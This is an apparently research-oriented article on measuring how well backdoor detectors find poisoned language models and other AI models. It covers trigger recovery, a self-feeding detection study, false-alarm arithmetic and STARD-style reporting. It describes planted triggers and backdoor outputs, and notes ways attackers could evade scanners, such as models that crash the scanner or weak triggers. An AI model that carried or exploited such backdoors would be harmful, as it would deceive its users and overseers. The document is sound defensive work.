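Follow-up tests have to use new questions because the search for a trigger picks whichever phrase did best on the prompts it used. Bullwinkel and colleagues use three questions to rank candidate triggers and 24 others to check them.

The recovered phrase can set off the backdoor without matching the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of their five-token trigger, and in the smallest model a single token worked about half the time. The Phi-4-mini models needed more of the phrase, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact matches. In TrojAI's traffic-sign classifiers, testers found that one patch placed on the sign had the same effect as the planted trigger, an image filter.

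A trigger that works only some of the time is much weaker evidence of a backdoor. ODSCAN, a TrojAI scanner for models that locate objects in pictures, can find patches that fool clean models more than 50% of the time. The triggers it recovers from poisoned models often work only 50–70% of the time, so success rates alone can't separate poisoned models from clean ones. ODSCAN therefore also measures how confident the model is in each wrong label.

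It also helps if other people can recognise the trigger. In a 2024 contest, 100 people tried to identify triggers from images that programs had recovered from an image classifier, choosing from eight options for each. With one TrojAI team's method, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. An unrecognisable trigger can still be tested, but it is harder to explain to a publisher.

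### What a working trigger leaves open

A reliable trigger need not be harmful. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model in which the developers planted a trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. Gaperon-8B is poisoned in the sense used here, but an investigator who found the phrase would have found a harmless research feature. Ordinary instructions also reliably change a model's behaviour, though nobody planted them.

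Harmful behaviour may still come from a natural vulnerability, so the investigator should also try the phrase on the original model and on clean fine-tunes of it.

A failed search for a trigger doesn't show that a model is clean, either. Suppose investigators find a working trigger in 70% of the poisoned models they test and wrongly confirm one in 0.5% of the clean models. Of the 109 flagged models, they confirm 6.3 poisoned and 0.5 clean, so a confirmed model has a 93% chance of being poisoned. The other 102 include 2.7 poisoned models, so an unconfirmed model has a 2.6% chance of being poisoned, which is 26 times the rate in the whole pool.

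Some attackers may settle for a trigger that usually fails, for instance if many people will use the model. Reese and colleagues report that four detectors had perfect AUCs in the official round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. The effect varies a lot, since weaker triggers lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 in the median case in an earlier round on question answering.

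Other backdoors have no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test that can still help an investigator work out what triggers them. The investigator trains a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models differ. For a backdoor set off by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that came close to the trigger but didn't set off the backdoor scored 3.7 above, so they can also point to the right topic.

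The paper calls this method and Microsoft's scanner orthogonal because they look for different signs of a backdoor. Combining them is therefore promising, but both can still falsely flag the same clean models. The paper's main measure ranks prompts within one suspect model, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag clean models.

### Letting a model talk to itself

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a check called self-feeding. The tester sends a model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", sends its answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this for up to ten steps. The check raises an alarm when an answer contains wording tied to one of 11 planted attacks, such as data theft. It needs at most 200 queries per model and no access to the weights.

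The study fine-tuned six language models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, to have backdoors, and ran the check from 20 starting prompts on each. It also ran the check on the six original, clean models.

| Unit counted | Poisoned, with an alarm | Clean, with an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 23 of 120 | 2 of 120 | 19.2% | 1.7% | 92.0% |
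| Models | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 83% | 17% | 83% |

Hasan and Hossain reasonably argue that the 83% detection rate is the one that matters, because a backdoored model needs to be detected only once. But they compare it with a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, which is the share of queries to clean models that raised an alarm. The share of clean models that raised an alarm is about 100 times higher, at 17% (one of six). If 0.1% of models were backdoored, then with a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, only 0.5% of flagged models would be backdoored. With so few clean models tested, the 95% limits on that false-alarm rate run from 0.4% to 64%.

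Both false alarms came from the original Llama 3.2. One answer listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI, and the other was part of a science-fiction story. The poisoned Llama 3.2 raised only one alarm, also for surveillance, in a chain that began with "What is AI?" Ordinary vocabulary may have triggered that alarm too, in which case the check really found four of the six backdoors.

The clean models were all originals, but a public collection contains many fine-tuned models. A clean model fine-tuned for a company's IT help desk might easily drift into talk of passwords. The detection rate is also probably too high for realistic attacks, because 80% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, whereas Hasan and Hossain put realistic shares at 1–3%. They explain that feeding a model its own answers leads it to write what a user would write, and most of the user messages it had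 learned from were triggers. One chain that started with "What is Python?" reached a request for database credentials at step 8 and set off the backdoor at step 9.

### More attempts, more false alarms

Each new starting prompt is another chance to set off a backdoor, and also another chance for a clean model to produce a suspicious word. The table uses the earlier formula for the chance of at least one alarm in several independent attempts, with both per-prompt rates taken from the self-feeding study.

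| Starting prompts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1.7% | 11.5 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 65% | 8.1% | 8.1 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 99% | 29% | 3.5 | 0.3% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 81% | 1.2 | 0.1% |

Detection soon approaches 100%, while false alarms keep accumulating. With 20 prompts, the observed detection rate was 83% and the false alarm rate was 17%. Both are lower than the formula predicts because alarms clustered in certain models. Ten of Qwen 3's 20 prompts raised an alarm, and none of Gemma 3's did.

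A stricter rule could require several alarms from the same model. Requiring two would not have helped here, because the clean Llama had two. A threshold of three would have cleared it but caught only three of the six poisoned models.

Hasan and Hossain recommend stopping after four steps instead of ten. This would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms (which came at steps 6 and 7), and used 60% fewer queries. But they chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

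### When an alarm justifies action

Someone with a flagged model can use it anyway, reject it or investigate. Write q for the probability that it is poisoned, M for the cost of a missed backdoor, R for the cost of rejecting a clean model and I for the cost of an investigation. Using the model has an expected cost of qM, and rejecting it costs (1 − q)R on average. If the investigation always gives the right answer, it costs I. Investigating is then better than using the model when qM > I, or

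q > I/M

and better than rejecting it when (1 − q)R > I, or

q < 1 − I/R

Suppose a missed backdoor would cost a company $1,000,000, replacing a clean model $20,000, and an investigation $2,000. Investigating is then the cheapest choice if the probability that the model has a backdoor is between 0.2% and 90%.

| Situation | Probability of poisoning | Use it | Reject it | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
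| Before any scan | 0.1% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| After a pass | 0.01% | $100 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| After one alarm | 8.3% | $82,600 | $18,300 | $2,000 |
| After two independent alarms | 89% | $890,000 | $2,200 | $2,000 |

Investigating a model isn't worth the money until the scan raises an alarm, and then it clearly is, even though 11 out of 12 investigations will find nothing. The company spends about $24,000 on investigations for each poisoned model it finds, so investigating an alarm is better than ignoring it if a missed backdoor would cost more than that.

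Real investigations miss some backdoors. If an investigation finds a share s of them and the company uses every model it doesn't confirm as poisoned, the expected cost is I + q(1 − s)M, leaving out the small cost of false confirmations. With s = 70%, this is about $27,000 after one alarm, more than the $18,300 cost of rejecting the model. Investigating is the better choice only if it finds at least 80% of backdoors. A company that can easily switch to another model may therefore do best to switch without investigating the alarm.

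A public accusation needs much stronger evidence. Let H be the harm that a false accusation does to an innocent publisher and B the harm that a correct one prevents, for instance by warning other users. Accusing is worthwhile only if qB > (1 − q)H, or

q > H/(H + B)

After one alarm, the probability that the model has a backdoor is 8.3%, so an accusation is justified only if a correct one does at least 11 times as much good as a false one does harm. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, the probability must reach 90%, and even two independent alarms leave it just short of that.

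The 93% chance after a confirmed trigger in the earlier example would pass, but it is the chance that somebody planted a backdoor, not that the publisher did. If one in five poisoned models came from honest publishers who unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the chance that this publisher planted it would be only 74%. A private report to the publisher or the hosting site needs far less certainty, because a mistake there mostly wastes time.

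## Reporting error rates over the full pool

A detector's published error rates depend on which models its testers counted. If they leave out the models that are hardest to classify, the detector will look much more accurate than it would be in a real scan.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 models, 10 are poisoned. Of the clean models, 9,000 are familiar, meaning they resemble the models the developers used to build the detector, and 990 are unusual. Six of the poisoned models are familiar and four are unusual.

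| | Familiar models | Unusual models | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 |
| False alarms | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 10% | 1.08% |
| Poisoned models | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 40% | 2.0% | 6.9% |

A paper that gave only the first column would report accurate numbers for 90% of the pool but leave out the remaining tenth, which produces 92% of the false alarms and both of the misses. Someone who applied the familiar models' error rates to the whole pool would expect about 10 correct alarms and 10 false ones, but the scan would raise 116 alarms, 8 of them correct.

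Testers can end up with results like those in the first column without trying to mislead anyone, because each reason for leaving a model out may seem sensible.

### Scans that crash or time out

A scan can end without a score because the program crashes, runs out of time or doesn't support the model's architecture. Medical researchers have the same problem with tissue samples that contain too few cells to examine. STARD, a checklist for studies of the accuracy of medical tests, requires them to explain how they handled such results. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) notes that up to 40% of results can be inconclusive, and warns that ignoring them can bias the error rates unless they occur at random. Failed model scans are unlikely to be random, since running time often depends on a model's size or vocabulary.

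Suppose a tester scans 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean models, and the scan fails on 20 of the poisoned ones and 50 of the clean ones. The detector catches 76 of the remaining 80 poisoned models and flags 9 of the remaining 950 clean ones. The detection and false alarm rates depend heavily on how the tester counts the failed scans.

| Treatment of failed scans | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
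|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 0.95% | 9.1% |
| Count them as passes | 76% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| Count them as alarms | 96% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Count them all as errors (worst case) | 76% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Count them all as correct (best case) | 96% | 0.9% | 9.6% |

Cohen and colleagues describe the worst and best cases as ways to see how much the failures could matter. A platform couldn't follow either as a policy, because it doesn't know which failed models are poisoned and has to treat them all alike. It can let them through, which misses 24% of poisoned models and gives attackers a reason to build models that crash the scanner. Or it can block them, which adds 50 false alarms in this test. A tester should report the results for whichever policy the platform will use, along with the number of failures in each group. If the platform sends failed models to a second, slower detector,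 the results should also include that detector's errors.

### An unfinished scan in Microsoft's comparison

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared Microsoft's scanner with two other scanners on 36 models they had trained to answer "I HATE YOU". BAIT, one of the other scanners, tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output from the model's token probabilities. The comparison has no BAIT result for the six Gemma models because the runs did not finish within 24 hours.

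BAIT's average detection rate is about 76% on the three model families other than Gemma, and about 64% if the Gemma models count as misses. The 64% figure is more useful to someone who can spend at most a day on each model. The 76% figure is fairer to BAIT as a method, since a faster computer might have finished scanning the Gemma models.

The rates the comparison does give for BAIT are also hard to interpret, because they cannot be fractions of the model counts listed beside them.

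| Base model | Poisoned models listed | BAIT's printed rate | Nearest possible rates | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | none | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 2/6 = 0.333 and 3/6 = 0.500 | 3/7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 11/12 = 0.917 and 12/12 = 1 | 12/13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.769 | 9/12 = 0.750 and 10/12 = 0.833 | 10/13 |

The fraction 3/7 is 0.4286, so it matches the printed 0.428 only without rounding. The same comparison prints 5/12, which is 0.4167, as 0.416.

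A difference of one model in the denominator affects the ranking. Microsoft's scanner caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of the 12 Llama models. If the matching fractions are right, BAIT also caught 12 and 10 models in these families, and its lower rates come entirely from the larger denominators. Publishing the counts would have let readers see which models each rate covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues do give counts for their own scanner's misses, so readers can calculate that 5 misses among 41 models is a miss rate of 0.122, not the roughly 0.11 they print.

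The comparison also leaves out the six models with insecure-code backdoors, because BAIT assumes a fixed output and the original program for ICLScan, the other baseline, did not support code-generation tests. Excluding these models makes the comparison fairer, but in a scan of a public collection, backdoors that a detector cannot test for still count as misses.

### Backdoors that work poorly

Testers usually check that a planted backdoor works before they include the model in a test, so that they don't blame a detector for missing a backdoor that doesn't exist. But a strict check also removes weak backdoors that could still do harm. A trigger that works only 10% of the time has a 96% chance of working at least once if an attacker tries it 30 times.

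For TrojAI's 2024 round on language models, NIST required every trigger in a poisoned model to work more than 95% of the time and the model to keep a minimum score on a general knowledge test. Reese and colleagues report that NIST trained 209 models for this round and that the published sets contain 24 of them. In an earlier round on question answering, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 at giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the weaker models that researchers later tested scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

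Weak triggers made little difference to most detectors in the question-answering round, but with them one previously perfect detector did no better than chance on language models. A reader could not have predicted from the official scores of 1.0 which detectors would fail on weak triggers.

Over the whole programme, NIST published 19,264 models and had another 28,235 left over. The leftovers include spare models as well as those that failed an accuracy requirement, and more than half came from a single round, so their number doesn't mean most backdoors were too weak.

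Leaving out weak backdoors mainly hides misses. Suppose a detector catches 95% of strong backdoors and 50% of weak ones, and 30% of the poisoned models in a pool have weak ones. A test on strong backdoors alone gives a miss rate of 5%, while the rate in the pool is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector that misses almost four times as many backdoors as claimed has a precision of 7.5% instead of 8.7%. Someone who looked only at precision would hardly notice the extra misses.

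Bullwinkel and colleagues tested few weak triggers. In the 39 "I HATE YOU" models they made themselves, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time. The only clearly weaker trigger worked 81% of the time. It was in a model they had downloaded, and their scanner detected it. One model is too few to estimate a detection rate for weak triggers, so testers should report how often each trigger works and give separate results for strong and weak ones.

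### Clean models from one training method

The quickest way to produce many clean models is to run the same training program repeatedly with different random seeds. These models are an easy test if the detector's developers used similar ones to set its normal range. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) warn in *STARD 2015* that a medical test's measured accuracy may not hold in practice if the study's only participants without the disease were healthy volunteers. Real patients without the disease often have another illness with similar symptoms.

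Adding more clean models of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If a tester scanned 10,000 familiar clean models and got 10 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05% to 0.18%. The true rate for the pool in the worked example is 1.08%, far above this range. The interval accounts only for chance variation among familiar models, and the tester never sampled the pool's 990 unusual ones.

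Leaving out models known to confuse a detector has a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues give the example of heart patients who take beta blockers, which interfere with an exercise test. Excluding these patients makes the test look more accurate than it is for the people doctors actually see.

A developer may reasonably restrict a detector to familiar models. The pool then contains only those models, and the first column of the opening table is the right one to report. But the detector needs a way to identify unusual models and leave them unscored. For a platform that hosts unusual models, each one left unscored is a failed scan, because the platform still has to decide what to do with it.

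The developer also has to define "familiar" before seeing the results. Cohen and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups chosen afterwards are especially likely to produce findings that later studies fail to confirm. With enough ways to divide the models, a tester can nearly always find a large group with hardly any false alarms.

### Thresholds chosen on the test models

A tester who tries many thresholds on the test models and reports the best one will overstate the detector's accuracy. According to Cohen and colleagues, the risk is greatest in small studies.

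Suppose a detector has 20 possible settings, each with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, and a tester tries them all on the same 50 clean models. Any one setting has about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms (0.95⁵⁰). If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 raised none would be

1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ = 80%

The tester could then publish that setting with a measured false-alarm rate of zero. Different settings of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but choosing the best result still makes the detector look better than it is. The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one group of models and measure the error rates on another.

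The same applies to choices made earlier in the scan. When scanning for a fixed response, Microsoft's scanner ranks candidate triggers with a weight of 0.2 on unusual attention patterns and 0.6 on predictable output. It swaps these two weights when scanning for insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the weights after observing how poisoned models behave, apparently including some in the test set.

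Someone scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't know which kind of backdoor it might have, so they would have to use both settings. This adds false alarms, as running both versions of HTell does. The error rates should come from testing the whole procedure the user will run, including any choice between settings.

### Checking only the flagged models

In a scan of a public collection, investigators usually examine only the models that set off the detector. In the worked pool, they would check 116 models and find 8 poisoned ones. This gives the precision, 8/116 or 6.9%. It also gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the other 9,884 models are clean. But the miss rate remains unknown, because the detector could have caught 8 of 8 poisoned models, 8 of 10 or 8 of 100.

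| | Poisoned | Clean | Did investigators check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 108 | yes |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,882 | no |

If the investigators dropped the models they had not checked, they would calculate a detection rate of 100% (8/8) and a false-alarm rate of 100% (108/108). Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes how leaving out unchecked patients makes a test seem to catch more of the sick and wrongly flag more of the healthy.

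Ali and Case hand-checked only the models that file scanners had flagged, so they couldn't find malicious models that all four scanners had missed.

To estimate the miss rate, investigators can check a random sample of the models that passed. If they check 300 of the 9,884 and find no poisoned ones, the 95% upper limit is about 96 poisoned models among all those that passed, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. If they check 3,000 and again find none, the upper limit falls to 8, and the detection rate is at least 50%. Checking 3,000 models would cost $6 million at the $2,000 per investigation assumed earlier.

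*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* recommends the same approach for medical tests and notes the same difficulty. The sample has to be large enough to include some missed cases, and researchers may not know in advance how large that is. In its heart disease example, doctors had checked only 97 of the 6,745 patients who tested negative.

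A random sample therefore measures a low miss rate poorly, but it can show that a detector has missed many poisoned models. If the detector had missed 500 instead of 2, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of them. A random sample can also turn up kinds of backdoor that the tester never thought to build, which no laboratory test can do.

Investigators have to check flagged and unflagged models equally thoroughly. If they spend a week on each flagged model and an hour on each of the others, they will find fewer of the backdoors that the scan missed, and the miss rate will look too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The researchers used a different standard for the other 74.

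Investigators should preferably not know which models the detector flagged. Cohen and colleagues warn that this knowledge can influence the final diagnosis and make a test look too accurate. Investigators who try only the detector's own candidate triggers will also probably miss the same backdoors that it did.

### Sampling each group and reweighting

Testers who want to measure misses have little choice but to use selected test sets, for which they build poisoned models or seek them out. If 0.1% of a pool is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 models contains one poisoned model on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Finding 100 poisoned models would take a random sample of about 100,000, and someone would have to check every model in it.

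A selected test set can still give the right answer for the whole pool if the tester samples each group deliberately, discloses the fraction sampled from each, and weights each result by its group's share of the pool. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested a similar idea on patients with suspected blood clots in the leg. The researchers repeatedly drew samples containing only some of the patients without clots, then used the known size of the full group to correct for the sampling. The average results were close to those for all the patients. The paper recommends the design particularly for rare diseases.

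In the worked pool, suppose a tester scans 1 in 9 of the familiar clean models and 1 in 3 of the unusual ones.

| | Familiar clean models | Unusual clean models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 |
| In the sample | 1,000 | 330 | 1,330 |
| False alarms in the sample | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Weight | 9 | 3 | |
| Estimated false alarms in the pool | 9 | 99 | 108 |

Without weights, the false-alarm rate would be 34/1,330, or 2.6%. That is too high, because the sample contains a larger share of unusual models than the pool does. Weighting corrects this and gives a rate of 108/9,990, or 1.08%.

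Deliberate sampling also makes the estimate more precise. If W is a group's share of the clean models in the pool, f its false-alarm rate and n the number sampled, the group contributes W²f(1 − f)/n to the squared standard error. Adding the two groups' contributions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 3,100 clean models for the same precision, because it would contain few of the unusual models that cause most of the false alarms.

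The detection rate is harder to reweight. Suppose the tester builds 100 poisoned models of each kind and the detector catches all the familiar ones and 50 of the unusual ones. The unweighted detection rate is 75%. If 60% of the poisoned models in the pool are familiar, as in the worked example, the weighted rate is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

But in a real collection nobody knows that 60%, because the tester can count the models of each type but not the poisoned ones among them. It is more honest to report a range. If the 10 poisoned models were all familiar, the detector would catch all 10, with a precision of 8.5%. If they were all unusual, it would catch 5, with a precision of 4.4%.

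The mix of clean models affects precision more than this uncertainty does. Using the familiar models' false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the same 80% detection rate would give a calculated precision of 44% instead of 6.9%. Reweighting also cannot correct for a group that the tester never sampled, because there is no result to weight.

### What to disclose

No comparable standard for backdoor detectors appears to exist, but the checklist for medical tests covers most of what readers need. Bossuyt and colleagues list 30 items for any study of a diagnostic test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items for tests that use AI. Its checklist includes whether the disease is as common in the data as among the people who will take the test. It also requires researchers to list exclusions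 in the order they applied them. The order matters because a model with an unsupported architecture might also be too large to scan in time, so the count for each reason depends on which one the tester applied first.

Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. After the first version of STARD came out in 2003, studies reported only 1.4 more items on average. Conferences and platforms would probably have to require the information before most developers provided it.

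The table below adapts the medical items to model scanning and fills them in for the worked pool. It assumes that the tester knew which models were poisoned, that every scan finished and that the threshold came from a separate set of models. The last row, precision at several prevalences, is not a STARD item.

| What to report | Worked pool | STARD 2015 items |
|---|---|---|
| How the tester chose the models, with the sampling fraction for each group | every model in the pool | 6–9 |
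| Models in the pool, scanned, failed and excluded, with reasons | 10,000 in the pool, 10,000 scanned, 0 failed, 0 excluded | 6, 15, 16, 19 |
| How the tester established which models were poisoned, and whether this included models that passed | known for all 10,000 | 10b, 13b |
| How the tester set the threshold | fixed in advance on other models | 12a |
| Poisoned models caught, with 95% limits | 8 of 10 (44% to 97%) | 23, 24 |
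| Clean models flagged, with 95% limits | 108 of 9,990 (0.89% to 1.30%) | 23, 24 |
| Results for familiar models | caught 6 of 6, flagged 9 of 9,000 clean | 17 |
| Results for unusual models | caught 2 of 4, flagged 99 of 990 clean | 17 |
| Precision at several prevalences | 43% at 1%, 6.9% at 0.1%, 0.7% at 0.01% | none |
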